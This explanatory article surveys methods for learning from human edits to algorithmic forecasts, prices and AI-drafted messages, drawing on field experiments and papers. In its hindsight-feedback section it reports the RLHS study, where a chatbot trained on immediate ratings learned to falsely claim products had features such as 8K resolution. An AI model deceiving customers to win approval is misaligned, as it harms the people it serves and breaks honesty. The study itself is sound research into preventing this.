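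A related patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), adds the previous week's sales and whether the planner also adjusted that week's forecast. In its data, an adjustment predicted about 1.4 extra units of sales, but only about 1.1 if the planner had also adjusted the week before. Repeated adjustments may predict fewer extra sales because they are partly habit, but it may also be that a promotion sells less in its second week.

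These corrections work only while planners keep behaving as they did. Brau and colleagues calculated them afterwards, so the planners could not react to them. Planners who find out that the system uses a quarter of each adjustment may start making their adjustments four times as large. A new forecasting system can also change their behaviour. McKinley and colleagues found that people react more strongly to poor forecasts when they come from AI.

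### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose shoppers want 150 units of a product. The system forecasts 100, and the shop stocks 100 and sells them all, so the forecast looks perfect. If the planner had cut the forecast to 80 and the shop had stocked that many, it would have sold them all too, and the cut would have looked right.

In this shop, a lowered forecast can never turn out too low, but a raised one can turn out too high. This effect could explain part of the good record of downward adjustments in the forecasting studies, although companies usually hold spare stock, which limits it.

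Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting hopeless. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued that a forecast can still match the outcome it causes, as long as a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the shop, forecasts of 80 and 100 both match the sales they cause, but you can't tell from either that shoppers want 150.

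One solution is to make a separate forecast for each action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of a government that introduces social distancing in response to any forecast of many Covid-19 cases. If distancing always works, a single forecast will be wrong, because predicting many cases leads to few and predicting few leads to many. Separate forecasts of many cases without distancing and few cases with it can both be right.

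The shop could likewise forecast its sales for a stock of 100 and for a stock of 200. This assumes that the forecast affects sales only through the stock, and the shop needs some experience of holding 200. A planner's bad edits can provide that experience. If the planner doubles a forecast of 100 on a hunch, the shop stocks 200 and learns that 150 people wanted the product. Charles River Associates' *Human in the loop dynamic pricing* summarizes a similar result for prices, that managers' early overrides can be valuable because they improve the data the algorithm learns from.

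### Accepting only some edits

A company can decide which edits to accept instead of correcting every one. Wibowo (2024), in *When and how to adjust statistical forecasts in supply chains?*, used more than 12,000 forecasts from five companies to choose among keeping the statistical forecast, following the human judgment, and averaging the two.

The study used a policy tree, a short set of decision rules that a computer selects to maximize the average gain in accuracy. Two facts were enough to choose an action: whether the person wanted to raise or lower the forecast, and how accurate the statistical forecast had been. The rules improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 11 percentage points over the baseline. They take little effort to use, and a manager can read them.

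In an MIT thesis, Baker trained models to predict whether an override would improve a forecast by more than a set amount. The models were right about 80% of the time at a sporting goods retailer. The same two facts mattered, along with the size of the override compared with the normal variation in sales. The 80% is hard to judge without knowing what share of overrides improved the forecast by that amount. If only 30% did, a model that rejected every override would be right 70% of the time.

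A developer who filters a log this way must use only facts known before the outcome. Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 90 or 110 units, and the planner always raises the forecast from 100 to 110. If the developer keeps only the edits that improved the forecast, every remaining case has a forecast of 110 and sales of 110. A system trained on those cases will forecast 110, although average sales are 100.

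Rules also give people a reason to get around them. If the system ignores small adjustments, planners may make larger ones, which would destroy the link between size and accuracy that made the rule work. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) takes a more selective approach, using human judgment to distinguish cases the algorithm cannot tell apart.

### Blocking some edits at random

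When somebody changes a price, the company never finds out what would have happened at the old one. Blocking some changes at random lets the company compare results at the old and new prices, including any effect the change has on customers.

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) did this at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets each product's discount separately for each country. Managers can replace it with a larger discount, but theirs is the same in every country. These overrides affected about 7% of prices and 15% of revenue.

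The first experiment included only the half of the overrides that the company's model predicted would do worst. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days, without the managers' knowledge. The researchers randomized groups of similar products together, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality.

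| Effect of blocking, on products with overrides | Overrides expected to do worst | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% is less dramatic than it looks, because one half of these products was making a loss with the overrides in place. Splitting the second experiment by the model's predictions gives a more useful result. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though that result wasn't statistically significant. Zalando could therefore gain by blocking only some overrides, and a log of the better half would make better training data than the full log.

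Two weeks may be too short to judge a discount, though. Managers often cut prices to clear stock, and a winter coat that doesn't sell in February may need a much bigger discount in April. An experiment can precisely measure the wrong outcome if it leaves out what the editor was trying to achieve.

The value of overrides can also depend on the product. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* reports that overrides at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products in their growth stage.

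With random blocking, the company loses some good edits while the test runs. That is acceptable for edits to the price of boots, but nobody should randomly block a doctor's correction to a dose. There, researchers have to rely on differences that arise without an experiment, like the assignment of defendants to judges in the bail study.

### Asking for what the system doesn't know

A planner's final forecast mixes private knowledge with the planner's own interpretation of past sales, which the system usually analyzes better. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking the planner how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only the planner has.

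Suppose the events a planner knows about typically move sales by 20 units, and the planner misjudges their effect by about 10. A planner who makes a whole forecast also misreads past sales by about 20. If these are standard deviations and the errors are independent, the events add 400 to the system's average squared error. With the best possible weighting, using the planner's whole forecast reduces that 400 to 222, while using only the planner's estimate of the events' effect reduces it to 80.

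Ibrahim and colleagues prove that this advantage grows as people make more random errors in using public information and shrinks as they make more in using private information. A perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported the theory.

People who edit a draft may add more than what they know. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have useful information. If so, a planner who guesses 120 might change a draft forecast of 100 to 110 whether or not there is a promotion that day.

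The answers still need checking against results. In the first laboratory experiment by Brau and colleagues, some participants estimated only the effect of the special event, without seeing the system's forecast. When the system used those estimates unchanged, the average error was 0.49, worse than the 0.38 from ordinary adjustments. People may also be unable to separate their own information from what is already in the system, like the pharmaceutical managers who adjusted for recent sales that the model already included.

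Recording the reason for each edit can help separate truth from habit. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent at the travel company Trip.com that revises forecasts and logs every change. The agent can't overwrite the original forecast. For each change, it records the event, the dates affected, the expected direction, the evidence and its confidence. When the actual figures arrive, the system compares them with the original and revised forecasts and stores a note for next time.

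For one Chinese air route during the 2026 Spring Festival, the agent looked up ticket sales from the previous year's festival. Its average error was 102 tickets a day, compared with 857 for the original forecast. But this is only one route and one holiday. The original model also had no holiday information, so almost any sensible use of a calendar would have reduced the error.

The planner or the agent may have made up the stated reason for an edit afterwards. The reason becomes useful when somebody compares it with results. If forty edits labelled "weather" didn't improve the forecasts on average, the developer can stop training on them. Short lists of reasons are probably easier to use than free explanations. The retailer that worked with Brau and colleagues let planners give a second reason, but found these too vague and advised the researchers to ignore them.

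### Giving several editors the same draft

When several people edit the same drafts, a developer can separate what they noticed from what each of them always does. In this invented example, three planners adjust the same three forecasts without consulting each other:

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | +10 | +10 | +40 |
| Planner B | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| Planner C | −5 | −5 | +25 |

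Every planner raises draft 3 by 30 units more than the other two drafts, so they probably know something about that product. Planner A also adds 10 more than planner B to every draft, which looks like a habit. If A had edited only draft 3 and C only draft 1, the log would contain +40 and −5, and nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the products rather than the planners.

A simple model treats each edit as the sum of a draft effect, an editor effect and noise. The developer can estimate the editor effects and subtract them before training. The trained system then doesn't need the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can't learn to treat a careless reviewer differently. To start, the developer only needs to send a small share of drafts to a second editor, as long as the pairs of editors vary. Weighting reviewers by experience, as in the code review study, takes less work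 but doesn't separate their knowledge from their taste.

This doesn't remove a habit that all the editors share. If A, B and C all expect too much from promotions, the model will attribute the excess to draft 3.

Modelling each editor can also show where their judgment matters. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a pricing model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer. Showing salespeople the price from their own model raised profits by 11%, presumably because it made them more consistent. But Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also estimated that the salespeople's own prices earned more than the models' prices on unusual or complex quotes. A developer looking for editors' private knowledge in a log could start with the unusual or complex cases.

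### Planting known errors

A company can measure how many errors editors catch by putting errors in some drafts and counting the corrections. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

The 20 doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 13 to 15 of them didn't fix the errors adequately. All but one sent at least one reply with an error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

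If these ranges describe the individual drafts, 7 to 9 doctors sent each one unedited and 13 to 15 sent it with the error still in it. So roughly 4 to 8 doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. In a log, more than half of the faulty drafts would appear as edited, but only about a third or fewer would have been fixed.

A company can use the catch rate to estimate how many errors its editors missed. If editors catch 30% of planted errors and correct 12 real ones, there were probably about 40 real errors, and 28 got through. Small tests give only a rough estimate. With 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 43%, which puts the total number of real errors between about 28 and 70.

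Errors that an expert found in the system's unedited drafts make better test material than invented errors, which may be easier to spot. The company also needs a reliable way to stop planted errors from reaching a patient or customer.

### Asking again after the consequences

Editors may approve a draft because they can't foresee what it will lead to. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a shopping chatbot. Under ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer judged the chatbot right after choosing what to buy. Under the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the customer first found out whether the product had the feature they needed.

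They then tested the two chatbots with 200 people. Ratings run from 1 to 5. The benefit score is 1 for a suitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable purchase:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
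| Customers who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, so those ratings could not have shown which was better. The first chatbot had learned to claim, for instance, that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

Training used simulated consequences, which saves waiting for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it. That removes the reward for misleading people, but not errors that the chatbot and the simulation share. The simulation in this experiment could use a list of each product's features, but a model that wrongly believes a drug dose is safe may also simulate a patient who recovers.

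Hindsight is most useful for text and code, which have no sales figures to train on. A hospital could ask a clinician to edit an old note again after the patient's next visit, or a software company could ask a programmer to revise a change after a month of use. These second edits take time, and people may judge a sensible decision harshly because it turned out badly.

### Comparing with people who never saw the draft

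A draft influences the person who edits it and can keep them from noticing what it leaves out. A company can avoid both problems by taking a random sample of cases and giving another expert only the original information. The expert writes an answer or lists what a correct one must contain, and someone else compares the draft and the edited version with that answer or list.

Medical researchers have used parts of this method. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI-drafted replies with real responses from a dataset built with healthcare professionals. In a study described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, radiation oncologists judged replies without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them. They found that 7.1% of GPT-4's replies could put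 the patient at risk if left unedited, most often because they left out an urgent instruction. A doctor who reads only the patient's message would probably include that instruction, and comparing the doctor's reply with the AI draft would then reveal the omission.

This takes a lot of expert time, because the expert does the whole job again, but the sample can be small. If 5% of finished outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 is enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, though it will reveal little about any one editor.

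The study of eye surgeons showed that an independent answer isn't always better. Two experts should therefore answer the most important cases separately, and a third should settle their disagreements. All three may still share a habit of their profession, which only a later outcome would reveal.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Problem in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Edits contain real information in the wrong amount | Learn a correction from outcomes |
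| Certain kinds of edit usually do harm | Accept edits according to a tested rule |
| The edit itself changes the outcome | Block some edits at random |
| The final version mixes private knowledge with other motives and errors | Ask for the private information and the reason separately |
| One editor's taste looks like a fact about the draft | Give several editors the same draft |
| Nobody knows how many errors editors miss | Plant known errors |
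| Editors can't foresee the consequences | Collect feedback after the consequences |
| The draft influences the editor or hides an omission | Compare a random sample with answers from people who never saw the draft |
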